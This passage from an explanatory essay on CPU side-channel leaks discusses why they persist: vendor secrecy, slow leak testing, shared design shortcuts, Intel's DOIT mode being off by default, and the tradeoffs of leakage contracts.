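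Processors also stay in use for years after their replacements go on sale. In 2025, L1TF Reloaded exploited a flaw that had been public since 2018, because Google was still renting out affected machines.

Secrecy adds to the delay. Kamadan and colleagues had to reverse engineer the Rowhammer protection in 30 memory modules before they could show that it was inadequate. Secrecy hasn't stopped skilled attackers, and it prevents customers from comparing products before they buy, although a manufacturer can reasonably argue that publishing a design would help its competitors and give attackers a head start.

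A buyer can measure a processor's speed in an afternoon, whereas Oleksenko and colleagues needed 88 machine-days to test six processors for leaks. Competing manufacturers therefore tend to adopt similar shortcuts to gain speed. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Branch Target Reuse affected processors from all three brands. Changing brands would not have been a reliable defence. Manufacturers also leave some leaks unrepaired because they consider the risk low and the repair expensive.

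This affects even defences that slow programs very little, such as Intel's DOIT mode. LinuxSecurity's *Intel's "DOITM" Security Feature Not Intended For Always-On Use* reports that Linux developers considered leaving the mode on permanently, since the slowdown was minimal at the time. Intel's engineers replied that they hadn't designed it for constant use. Leaving it off by default lets Intel add new shortcuts to later processors, but every program that handles secrets then has to turn it on.

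A leakage contract could ease the conflict over secrecy, because a manufacturer can state what an instruction reveals without publishing the circuit. The greater drawback is that the contract would also restrict future designs. If a manufacturer promised that division revealed nothing, its engineers couldn't later adopt a faster way to divide by small numbers. Manufacturers that implement Zkt accept this kind of limit, but only for a chosen list of instructions.
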